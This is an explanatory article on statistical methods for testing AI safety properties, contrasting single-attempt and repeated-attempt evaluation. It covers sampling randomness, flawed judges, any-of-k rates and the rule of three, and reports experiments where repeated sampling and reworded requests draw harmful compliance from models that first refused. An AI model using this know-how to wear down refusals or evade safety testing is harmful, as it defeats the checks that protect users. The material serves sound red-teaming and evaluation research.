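# Single-attempt and repeated-attempt evaluation of AI safety properties

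## What counts as an attempt, a failure and a safety property

Single-attempt evaluation tests a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) by giving it each test prompt once and recording whether the answer breaks a rule. Repeated-attempt evaluation gives the model the same prompt several times, or follows the model over many uses, and records how often it breaks the rule. The two methods can give different results because the model draws each answer at random from a large range of possible ones. An unchanged model may refuse a request for dangerous instructions and later comply with the identical request.

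A safety property is a claim that a model, under stated conditions, does not do a stated thing. Two examples are "it does not explain how to make a nerve agent" and "it never spends more than its owner has approved". Both need more detail before they can be tested. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) discuss red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. They ask testers to specify three things before reporting any number: an exact criterion for the forbidden behaviour, the population of requests the claim covers, and the conditions and resources of the person making the requests. Testers must also choose how to combine many results into one figure, and that choice can change the figure more than any difference between models does.

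### How a model draws its answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. It then computes new probabilities from the text including that token, so one early draw can change the rest of the answer. If the first word of a refusal has probability 0.9 and the first word of a compliant answer has probability 0.1, about one answer in ten will start to comply.

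The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as the model computed them, lower values make the most likely tokens even more likely, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.99 and 0.01, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.75 and 0.25.

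At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. In theory this produces the same text every time, but in practice the text can vary. The *Method* page in Anthropic's developer documentation gives a default temperature of 1.0 and states that even 0.0 will not make results fully deterministic.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) distinguishes the intentional randomness of temperature sampling from unintentional randomness in the underlying computation. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the variation mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size changes with traffic and affects the order of the additions. Other users' traffic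 therefore slightly changes the token scores, which can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for the same work in a test on a smaller model.

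Output varies much more in some models than in others. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran 20 harmless prompts ten times each on two Claude models at temperature zero. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), gpt-4o-mini gave a different output about a quarter of the time, and llama3.1-8b did so less than a tenth of the time.

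The wording of an answer can change between runs without changing whether the model refuses. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical noise has little effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 and matters mostly between 0.2 and 0.8, so it should not change a refusal that the model is almost certain to give. Larsen (2026) tested refusals directly in *The Instability of Safety*, giving 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models. At temperature zero, the label on the answer (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) changed at least once in five runs for 5 to 12% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 1.0, it changed for 13 to 24%.

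Testers cannot always choose greedy decoding. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) cites Microsoft's documentation for Azure OpenAI, which lists temperature as unsupported for reasoning models (models that write out intermediate working before they answer), and DeepSeek's documentation, which says the setting has no effect on its reasoning model. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, says the same of Claude Opus 4.7. Testers of such models have to use the company's own sampling settings, and they have to ask more than once to find out how much the answers vary.

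### Labelling an attempt

An attempt is one sampled answer that a judge (a person, rule or model) can label as a failure or not. For an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a web browser, an attempt is one run from instruction to finish. A failure is an attempt in which the model does what the safety property forbids.

Suppose a supermarket chain forbids its staff to sell alcohol to anyone under 18, and inspectors send in 17-year-olds to check. Each visit is an attempt, each sale is a failure, and the inspector who examines the receipt is the judge.

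Under one of the two judges that Larsen used, Llama 3.1 8B complied fully in 5.9% of answers and partially in another 10.9%. For the same answers, the failure rate is therefore about 6% if only full compliance counts as a failure and about 17% if partial compliance also counts.

The judge can matter even more than that. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of attack on the safeguards of three models. One kind succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to a judge that looked only for stock refusal phrases, but on 2.7% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one target model and found that 31 restated the request instead of answering it, which the phrase-matching judge could not distinguish from compliance.

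Two models can also look different only because a judge makes different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models fail half the time and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. The measured rate is 60% if the judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 30% of safe answers, and 46% if it catches 76% of real failures and wrongly flags 16% of safe answers.

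Model judges also sample their verdicts. Larsen found 154 prompts on which Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same answer five times, and for nine of them the judge returned mixed labels. Such errors accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in a hundred, at random, will flag at least one of a hundred safe answers about 63% of the time.

### Rates over many attempts

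Testers can summarise labelled attempts in several ways. In the supermarket analogy, the chain stands for the model and each branch for a prompt. Suppose the chain has 200 branches.

| Measure | Definition | In the supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Per-attempt failure probability (p) | The chance that one fresh attempt on a given prompt is a failure | The branch by the station skips the age check one time in four, so its p is 0.25 |
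| Single-attempt rate | The share of prompts that fail when testers try each once | On one visit to each branch, 10 of the 200 sell: 5% |
| Any-of-k rate | The share of prompts with at least one failure in k attempts | Over ten visits to each branch, 38 sell at least once: 19% |
| All-of-k rate | The share of prompts on which all k attempts are free of failure | Over the same ten visits, 162 refuse every time: 81% |

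Testers cannot observe p directly, so they estimate it by repeating attempts. The expected value of the single-attempt rate is the average of p over all the prompts, and the all-of-k rate is one minus the any-of-k rate. The depth of a test is the number of attempts per prompt, and its breadth is the number of different prompts, so the ten-visit inspection has a depth of 10 and a breadth of 200.

Terms vary in the literature. Researchers who study attacks call this table's any-of-k rate ASR@k, for attack success rate at k, and some write "Top-1" or "best-of-k". "All" can also mean the reverse of what it means here. Monteuuis and colleagues count a prompt as a successful attack only if all k verdicts are "harmful", which measures how dependable an attack is. A prompt that yields three harmful answers in ten is a failure on the any-of-10 rate, does not count as safe on the all-of-10 rate, and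 is not a successful attack by their criterion.

Confusing these measures has led to wrong conclusions in print. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which a new attack method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The first figure came from picking the most promising of 392 answers to each request, and the second from a single answer. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. The new attack method may well be better, but we can't tell from those two figures.

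### What repetition can mean

Testers use "repeated" for four activities, and simple probability calculations are valid for only two of them. These calculations require independent attempts, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the chance of failure in the next.

Testers can give the model the same prompt many times, opening a new conversation with the same settings each time. The model carries nothing over between conversations, so these fresh attempts are independent and share one p. The supermarket equivalent is sending a different 17-year-old into the station branch each evening, so that no cashier has reason to connect the visits. Testers learn less from fresh attempts at temperature zero, because p is at or near 0 or 1 for most prompts and the model usually makes the same decision the second time.

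Making one attempt on each of many prompts also keeps the attempts independent, provided that testers do not choose later prompts based on earlier results. The prompts should also differ in substance, because a hundred rewordings of one request come close to testing a single prompt. Larsen removed near-duplicates before starting. Such a test estimates an average across the prompts and gives little information about any one of them. Similarly, a single visit to each of a chain's 200 branches gives a fair idea of the chain but almost no idea of the station branch, where staff will turn the visitor away three times in four.

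Attempts are no longer independent when the person asking adapts. If someone rewords a request after each refusal, the fifth attempt depends on the answers to the first four. The chance of failure may rise from one attempt to the next, in which case a failure rate measured from fresh attempts with the original wording can understate the danger. Nguyen and colleagues call such a sequence of revisions a "stream" and note that the formula for a fixed p does not necessarily describe it.

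Runs are not independent if an agent keeps notes between them, because it begins each run in a different state even if its instructions never change. The notes could make failures rarer if they record a correction, or more common if they record a forbidden shortcut that worked. Tests that wipe the agent's memory before each run don't measure this effect.

Economists make a related distinction between snapshot studies, which observe each participant once on a task, and repeated trials, in which each participant does the task many times and may learn from it. A person may therefore behave differently by the twentieth trial, whereas a model with fixed weights and no memory starts every fresh attempt in the same state.

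### Matching the measure to the harm

Some harms are complete after one failure. If a model gives a user working instructions for a weapon once, the user has them, however many times the model refused before. The any-of-k rate suits such cases, with k set to the number of times a determined person would ask. However, it assumes that the person can recognize the working answer. Someone who cannot tell correct instructions from plausible but wrong ones gains less from one good answer in a hundred, so the any-of-k rate is closer to an upper limit on the harm than to a measure of it.

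Mild flattery is different because each instance, such as praising a weak essay, does a little damage that adds up over conversations, so the average rate tracks the total damage. The any-of-k rate would be nearly useless here. If one model flatters in 2% of its answers to every prompt and another in 50%, both have an any-of-k rate of practically 100% over a thousand answers per prompt, although the second flatters twenty-five times as often.

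An agent that must respect a limit every time should be measured by the all-of-k rate. This equals one minus the any-of-k rate of breaches, but k is now the number of runs in the agent's ordinary workload, with no attacker involved. Suppose an agent processes 500 payments a month, each as a separate run, and exceeds its spending limit in one run out of a thousand. A single-run test would almost certainly find nothing wrong. If the runs are independent, the agent has only about a 61% chance of completing a month without a breach.

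## What probability theory lets one infer from a single attempt

The 61% figure for the payment agent comes from multiplying 0.999 by itself 500 times. The same calculation works for any prompt and any number of independent attempts. If a fresh attempt fails with probability p, it is clean with probability 1 − p. Independence means that the probabilities multiply, so the chance that k attempts are all clean is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

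chance of any failure in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p is 1%, the chance of at least one failure rises from 1% on one attempt to about 60% over 90 attempts, although the model is equally safe on every attempt. When p is small, this chance at first grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, k. It reaches about 63% when k equals 1/p and about 95% when k equals 3/p.

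Knowing p for a prompt makes it possible to predict the results of new attempts on it, but a single-attempt test estimates only the average of p over many prompts.

### From one prompt to many

The any-of-k rate for a set of prompts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the set. Putting the average p into the formula instead gives the wrong answer whenever p differs between prompts.

Putting an average success rate p into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k can greatly overstate the average chance of at least one success in k attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three problems for which a model wrote a working program with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. (These are successes, whereas a safety test counts failures, but the arithmetic is the same.) The average is about 0.36, for which the formula gives 99% with k = 10. The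 correct calculation treats each problem separately, giving practically 100%, 84% and 5%, which average to 63%.

Let m stand for the average of p, which is also the expected single-attempt rate. Knowing m alone confines the any-of-k rate to an interval:

m ≤ any-of-k rate ≤ 1 − (1 − m)^k

The lower limit holds because k attempts on a prompt are at least as likely to include a failure as one attempt is. The upper limit holds because the chance of any failure in k attempts rises steeply with p at first and then flattens. If two prompts have the same p, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves m unchanged, but the first prompt's chance of any failure rises by less than the second's falls. The any-of-k rate is therefore highest when all the prompts have the same p.

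A population of prompts reaches the lower limit when every prompt either always fails or never fails, because repeating a prompt then changes nothing. Suppose 1% of inspection visits to the 200-branch supermarket chain end in an illegal sale. If two branches always sell illegally and the others never do, inspectors who visit each branch 100 times will still catch only those two. If every branch sells illegally on 1% of visits, they will catch about 127 branches.

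Sampling settings can move a model between these limits. Greedy decoding keeps the any-of-k rate near the single-attempt rate, while higher temperatures can widen the gap. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models solved the most problems in a single attempt at a temperature of 0.2, and the most in 100 attempts at 0.8.

The range of repeated-attempt rates consistent with a single-attempt rate is often wide enough for the ranking of two models to reverse. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with two imaginary sets of three problems. The per-attempt probabilities of success are 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 in one set and 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 in the other, so the single-attempt rates are 53% and 13%. Over 20 attempts, the rates become 67% and 84%. If these were the failure probabilities of two models, a single-attempt test would rate the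 second as much safer, but a user who asked 20 times would be more likely to see the second fail.

The calculation is simpler when every attempt uses a new prompt, as when many unrelated people each ask one question, than when attempts repeat the same prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the chance of at least one failure over n different queries as one minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms, where p is each query's chance of failure. If the queries are independent random draws from a population whose average p is m, the chance of at least one failure, calculated before the queries are known, is exactly 1 − (1 − m)^n, however much p varies. A single-attempt rate therefore predicts how likely a group of one-time users is to see a failure, provided that the test prompts resemble theirs, but not how likely a persistent user is to get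 one by repeating the same request.

### Three populations with the same single-attempt rate

The table compares three populations of prompts, each with a single-attempt rate of 1%.

| Population of prompts | Any-of-1 | Any-of-100 | Any-of-10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| p varies between prompts according to a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution | 1% | about 22% | about 50% |
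| Every prompt has p = 1% | 1% | about 63% | about 100% |

A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe how a probability varies between 0 and 1. Its average depends on its two parameters, α and β, and equals α/(α + β), which here is 0.1/10, or 1%. With these values, most prompts are very safe and a few are unsafe. Half have a p below about 6 in 100,000, while about 2.4% have a p above 10%.

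Testing more prompts once each would not help distinguish the three populations. In all three, a randomly chosen prompt has a 1% chance of failing on its only attempt, so a test of ten million prompts would produce the same pattern of about 100,000 scattered failures whichever population they came from.

Retrying the failed prompts would help a great deal in telling these populations apart. Every retry fails if 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, one in a hundred fails if every prompt has p = 1%, and one in ten fails in the Beta population. The Beta figure is above 1% because prompts that failed the first time tend to have a high p. In general, the expected repeat rate is the average of p² divided by the average of p. A tester with ten failures can rule out the always-or-never population with a few retries, but needs perhaps a hundred retries to distinguish a 10% repeat rate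 from a 1% one.

How failures are distributed across prompts also affects what a developer should do. If the model always fails on 1% of prompts, the developer can find those prompts and train the model on them. If it fails on every prompt one time in a hundred, removing the prompts on which it happened to fail in the test would achieve nothing, because it is just as likely to fail on the others.

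### The Beta model and its tail

The Beta distribution makes the average over prompts easy to calculate. Its density at p is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

To get the all-of-k rate, multiply this by (1 − p)^k, the chance that k attempts on a prompt are all clean, and add up over all values of p. The multiplication only changes the second exponent, turning β into β + k, so the result is another Beta integral. Dividing it by the original one gives

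all-of-k rate = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / (Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k))

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. The any-of-k rate is one minus this. The same formula appears in Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, and in Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*.

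For whole numbers of attempts, the gamma functions reduce to a product of k fractions. Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt on a prompt is clean, given that all the earlier ones were. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the fractions are 9.9/10, 10.9/11, 11.9/12 and so on. The product of the first hundred is 78%, which leaves the 22% in the table. After 100 clean attempts, the chance that the next one fails has dropped from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,100. It drops because the prompts that are still clean by then are mostly those that had a low p all along, not because the model has become safer.

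For large k the formula simplifies to

all-of-k rate ≈ (Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)) × k^(−α)

which is a power law, meaning that multiplying k by a fixed factor always shrinks the rate by the same proportion. In the example it is about 1.25 × k^(−0.1). At 10,000 attempts, half of the prompts have never failed. Halving that share again takes 2^10, or about a thousand, times as many attempts, so the any-of-k rate reaches 75% only after some ten million attempts per prompt. If every prompt had p = 1%, another 69 attempts would be enough to halve the share.

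Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this slow decline to prompts with p close to zero. Each prompt's chance of staying clean falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the rate depends on p. After k attempts, almost all prompts with p much larger than 1/k have failed, and the ones that remain have p around 1/k or below. How quickly the remaining share shrinks depends on how many prompts have p that small. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of p near zero behaves like C × p^(b − 1), the all-of-k rate eventually falls as C × Γ(b) × k^(−b), and that under mild conditions the converse also holds. (Their theorems concern the negative logarithm of the any-of-k rate, which nearly equals the all-of-k rate when that rate is small.) If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, b is 1, and making ten times as many attempts leaves a tenth as many clean prompts. If b is 0.1, it leaves 79%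 as many.

The converse assumes that no block of prompts has p exactly equal to zero. If 30% of prompts never fail, the any-of-k rate will level off at 70%. If instead every prompt has p above some positive minimum, the clean share eventually falls exponentially and there is no power law. Behaviour over very many attempts therefore depends on the prompts with the lowest p, which an ordinary test measures worst.

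### What more attempts per prompt buy

Suppose that a tester makes n attempts on a prompt and sees c failures. An estimate of the any-of-k rate, for k no larger than n, comes from asking what would happen if someone picked k of those n results at random. The number of ways to pick k results is C(n, k), and the number of ways to pick k clean ones is C(n − c, k), so the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

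averaged over the prompts. Chen and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the test it averages to exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k. With one failure in ten attempts, for example, the estimated chance of a failure in five attempts is 50%, since a random five of the ten results include the failure half the time.

The more obvious method is to put the observed rate c/n into the original formula. In the same example this gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Chen and colleagues show that this method underestimates on average, and that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. This is again because the curve flattens, so a chance error that makes c/n too low moves the estimate more than an equal error upward. Chen and colleagues took 200 attempts per problem to estimate rates for k up to 100. The extra attempts reduce noise, because with exactly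 k attempts each prompt contributes only a yes or a no.

When k is larger than n, no unbiased estimate of (1 − p)^k, the probability of no failures in k attempts, can be calculated from n attempts. The expected value of anything calculated from n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while (1 − p)^k has degree k. For example, if a prompt produces no failures in 100 attempts, its p could plausibly be 1 in 1,000 or zero. Over 10,000 attempts, at least one failure is almost certain if p is 1 in 1,000, but there will be none if p is zero.

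Extrapolating beyond n therefore requires an assumption about how p varies. Feng and colleagues assume a Beta distribution and choose the α and β that best fit the observed failure counts. They use counts rather than rates because a rate based on a few attempts is noisy. They caution that the fitted values describe one combination of prompts, attack, model and judge, and may change if the prompts change.

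An assumption of this kind can fit the data well and still give wrong predictions. For example, if every p below 1 in 10,000 in the Beta(0.1, 9.9) population is set to exactly zero, about half of the prompts change, but the any-of-100 rate changes by only about 0.05 percentage points. No practical test with 100 attempts per prompt would distinguish the two populations. With a million attempts per prompt, the rate reaches 69% in the original population but levels off at 48% in the altered one. Later experiments test how well Beta-based extrapolation works on real models.

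### When a test finds no failures

Safety tests often end with no failures. This puts a limit on how large the failure probability p is likely to be, but does not show that p is zero.

If the true failure rate is p, then n independent attempts are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving gives the largest rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

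If a system has no failures in n independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 attempts without a failure, which the rule rounds to 300. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. The 95% describes the reliability of the method. If the true rate were 1%, only about one in twenty tests of 300 attempts would have no failures.

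The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this reasoning to tests that do find failures. In a two-sided 95% interval, the upper end is the failure rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer, and the lower end is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more. Three failures in 300 attempts give an interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. For zero failures, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is about 3.7/n, slightly higher than the rule of three's 3/n because that rule allows a 5% chance of error instead of 2.5%. The method uses exact binomial probabilities, and its intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. The common textbook formula (the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors) is useless when there are no failures because it gives an interval of zero width.

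A tester who wants to show a failure rate below 1% needs 299 attempts if none fail and 473 if one does. The tester should fix the number of attempts in advance, because someone who keeps going until the result looks good will meet the 1% target by luck too often.

If all 300 attempts use one prompt, the limit applies to that prompt's p and gives no information about other prompts. If they are single attempts on 300 randomly chosen prompts, the limit applies to the average m. An average of 1% is compatible with an any-of-100 rate of 63%, so a single-attempt test of this size that finds no failures offers little reassurance about a user who is willing to ask a hundred times.

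### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

This problem also arises in aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered systems that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours, or 114,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running in parallel, testing would take more than a century. They also considered building the system from several separately written programs and multiplying their small failure probabilities together. This calculation is valid only if the programs fail independently, and demonstrating independence at such low rates would take just as much testing.

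Littlewood and Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that for someone who starts without a strong opinion, a long failure-free period gives only about even odds that the next period of the same length will also be failure-free. For that person, a million clean attempts would leave roughly a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next million.

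The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is again three divided by the rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

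Language models are much easier to test than cars, because a developer can run thousands of attempts in parallel without hurting anyone. Three million attempts are feasible if a program judges the results. But Jones and colleagues put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and deployed use at billions of queries a day. At a billion relevant queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million would mean a thousand failures daily. To rule out more than about one failure a day, a developer would need three billion attempts without a failure.

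Evidence from outside the test, such as how the developers built the system, can justify a starting belief that the system is safe, which attempts without a failure then strengthen. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that a model cannot produce a certain chemical recipe, because the developers removed the relevant facts from its training data. The reviewer assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the recipe on each attempt. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail to produce it, Bayes' rule lowers that 10% to about half a percent.

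How much a series of failure-free attempts should reassure a reviewer depends heavily on which failure rates the reviewer considered possible beforehand. Suppose a reviewer assigns 90% probability to a system never failing and 10% to it failing once in 100,000 attempts on average. After 3,000 attempts without a failure, the 10% falls only to 9.7%. Littlewood and Strigini argued that anyone who is confident of an extremely low failure rate in software after a feasible test must have held most of that confidence before the test. Prior evidence can therefore help, but most of the reviewer's confidence then rests on it, so reviewers should examine it as closely as the test results.

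A second safeguard can also reduce the testing needed. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer one time in a thousand, and a separate program that screens its answers misses one harmful answer in a thousand. If the two fail independently, a harmful answer reaches the user one time in a million, and testing the model on about 3,000 prompts and the screen on about 3,000 harmful answers could support the two figures separately. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too, since an unusual phrasing that draws a harmful answer from the model may also help that answer get past the screen.

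### Clustering

The rule of three and the Clopper-Pearson interval require independent attempts. Fresh attempts on one prompt do not affect each other, but they share the same probability p, so they provide overlapping evidence about the average over all prompts. A second attempt on the same prompt therefore adds less information about that average than a first attempt on a different prompt.

The size of the effect follows from splitting the variance of one attempt into two parts. The between-prompt part, V_b, is the variance of p itself. The within-prompt part, V_w, is the average of p(1 − p), which is the randomness that remains once p is known. With N randomly chosen prompts and n attempts on each, the variance of the estimated average is

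(V_b + V_w/n) / N

In the Beta(0.1, 9.9) example, the variance between prompts, V_b, is 0.0009 and the variance within prompts, V_w, is 0.009. A test of 100 prompts with 100 attempts each therefore gives an estimate with a variance of 0.0000099, the same as 1,000 independent attempts would give. Statisticians call the ratio of actual attempts to the equivalent number of independent attempts the design effect, which here is 10,000/1,000, or 10. It equals 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of attempts per prompt and ρ is the share of the total variance that is between prompts, here 1/11.

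Adding more attempts per prompt brings quickly diminishing returns. Even with unlimited attempts, each prompt in the example counts as at most 11 independent attempts, so 100 prompts count as at most 1,100. If every prompt has the same p, ρ is zero and repeating prompts loses no information. At the other extreme, each prompt either always fails or never fails, so ρ is 1 and 10,000 attempts on 100 prompts count as only 100 independent attempts.

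Calculating a standard error as if all the attempts were independent makes a result look more precise than it is, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns against it. In the Beta example, this would give a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, when the correct figure is a little over 0.3. The remedy is to average the attempts on each prompt and then calculate the standard error from those averages.

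A test with no failures can mislead in the same way. In the Beta population, trying 300 prompts once each produces no failures about 5% of the time, while trying three prompts 100 times each produces none about 48% of the time. Both tests could report 300 attempts and no failures, but only the first justifies the 1% limit.

### Breadth or depth on a fixed budget

A fixed total of T attempts gives the most precise estimate of the average rate when each attempt uses a different prompt. With n attempts per prompt, there are T/n prompts, and the variance is (n × V_b + V_w)/T. Only the first term depends on n, and it is smallest at n = 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different kind of average, provided that new independent prompts are available and require no extra resources.

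Good test prompts do cost something, because an expert may have to write and check each one. If a new prompt costs as much as r attempts, minimising the variance for a given total cost gives

best number of attempts per prompt = √(r × V_w / V_b)

In the Beta example, V_w/V_b is 10. If writing a prompt takes as many resources as running 40 attempts, the best depth is 20 attempts per prompt. The best depth is lower when p varies more between prompts and higher when each prompt takes more resources to write.

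Repeated attempts at the same prompt also become worthwhile when there are no new prompts left. In a study of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance to differences between questions, so the first attempts are most useful when they go to new questions. Once every question has been used, repeating them can still remove some of the remaining randomness. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* works through a case in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a fixed number of questions, making two attempts at each cuts the variance by a third compared with making one, four attempts cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

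If the claim concerns only the prompts in a particular benchmark, the between-prompt part of the error disappears once the test includes them all. When the test includes only some of them, the formula in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) multiplies V_b by the share of the benchmark still untested. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for dividing a budget between new tasks and repeats. On a programming benchmark with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, the method gave narrower confidence intervals on average than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%.

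Testers can also give some prompts more attempts than others. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, recommends Neyman allocation, in which each question gets attempts in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. Testers don't know these standard deviations in advance, so they estimate them from a small first round. This is efficient for ordinary accuracy scores but risky for rare failures. A prompt that fails on 1% of attempts will show no failures in a first round of ten about 90% of the time. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, so it gets no more attempts. A tester looking for rare failures should set a minimum number of attempts for every prompt.

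Spreading attempts over more prompts is better only for estimating the average. Estimating the any-of-k rate without assuming a distribution requires at least k attempts on each prompt. With 10,000 attempts on the Beta population, trying 10,000 prompts once each measures the average to within about 0.2 percentage points, but the any-of-100 rate could still be anywhere between about 1% and 63%. Trying 100 prompts 100 times each measures the average only to within about 0.6 points, but it estimates the any-of-100 rate as 22%, give or take 8 points.

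A tester who needs both figures can split the budget. Using 5,000 attempts on single tries and 5,000 on trying 50 prompts 100 times each gives the average to within about 0.3 points and the any-of-100 rate to within about 11 points. The tester should choose the 50 prompts at random. Prompts that failed on the first try have a higher p than the rest, so choosing those would overestimate the any-of-100 rate for the whole population, though it would be a good way to find weaknesses.

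## Experiments that put the same prompt to a model many times

The direct way to measure how often a prompt leads to failure is to put it to the same model many times and count the failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public set of test prompts, in their plain wording and without any attack on the models' safeguards. They collected 10,000 answers to each request from five open-weight models at a temperature of 1.0, and one greedy answer for comparison. They scored the answers with a small language model that other researchers had trained to rate how much an answer would help someone with a harmful aim, and counted a score of 0.75 or more out of 1 as a failure.

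| Model | Requests that fail on one greedy answer | Requests that fail at least once in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% is five requests and 74.0% is about 230. Olmo-3-7B went from one request to 56.

In a smaller run on 100 of the requests, Llama-3.1-8B failed at least once in 100 answers on 11% of them. Roughly 60% of requests therefore seem to produce no failures in 100 attempts but at least one in 10,000, which is typical of prompts with p between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The any-of-k rate rises more steeply here than in the Beta example of the previous section, where it went from 22% to 50% over the same range. An ordinary test with one attempt per prompt would miss almost all such prompts. If 200 requests each have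 a p of 1 in 1,000, trying each once gives about an 18% chance of seeing any failure.

Whether Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B looked safer also depended on how many times each request was repeated. The two tied on greedy answers. At 100 answers per request Qwen looked worse, failing on 17% of the smaller set compared with 11% for Llama. Angell and colleagues report that the order reversed after 1,000 answers per request, and that by 10,000 Llama was about ten percentage points worse.

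The table overstates the effect of repetition because it compares one greedy answer with 10,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which changes both the number of answers and the sampling method. One answer per request at a temperature of 1.0 would be a fairer baseline. The rise from 11% to 74% largely avoids this problem because both figures come from random sampling, although the two sets of requests differ in size.

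Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat at a fixed temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. With one answer per request, none of their three judges found any failures. With 100 answers per request, even the judge that reported the fewest failures found at least one for 25 of the 50 requests. Repetition alone can evidently turn a perfect score into a poor one, at least for this older, fairly small model.

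### A prompt's usual behaviour

Larsen also resampled harmful prompts and concluded that far fewer attempts are enough. Larsen collected 20 answers to each of 876 prompts from each model, five at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen treated the most common label among the 20 answers as the prompt's true label and measured how often a smaller sample would give the same label. A single answer matched it for 92.5% of prompts and misclassified the other 7.5% (the paper's discussion section gives 7.6%). Samples of three answers matched it for 95.1% of prompts, and samples of ten for 97.8%.

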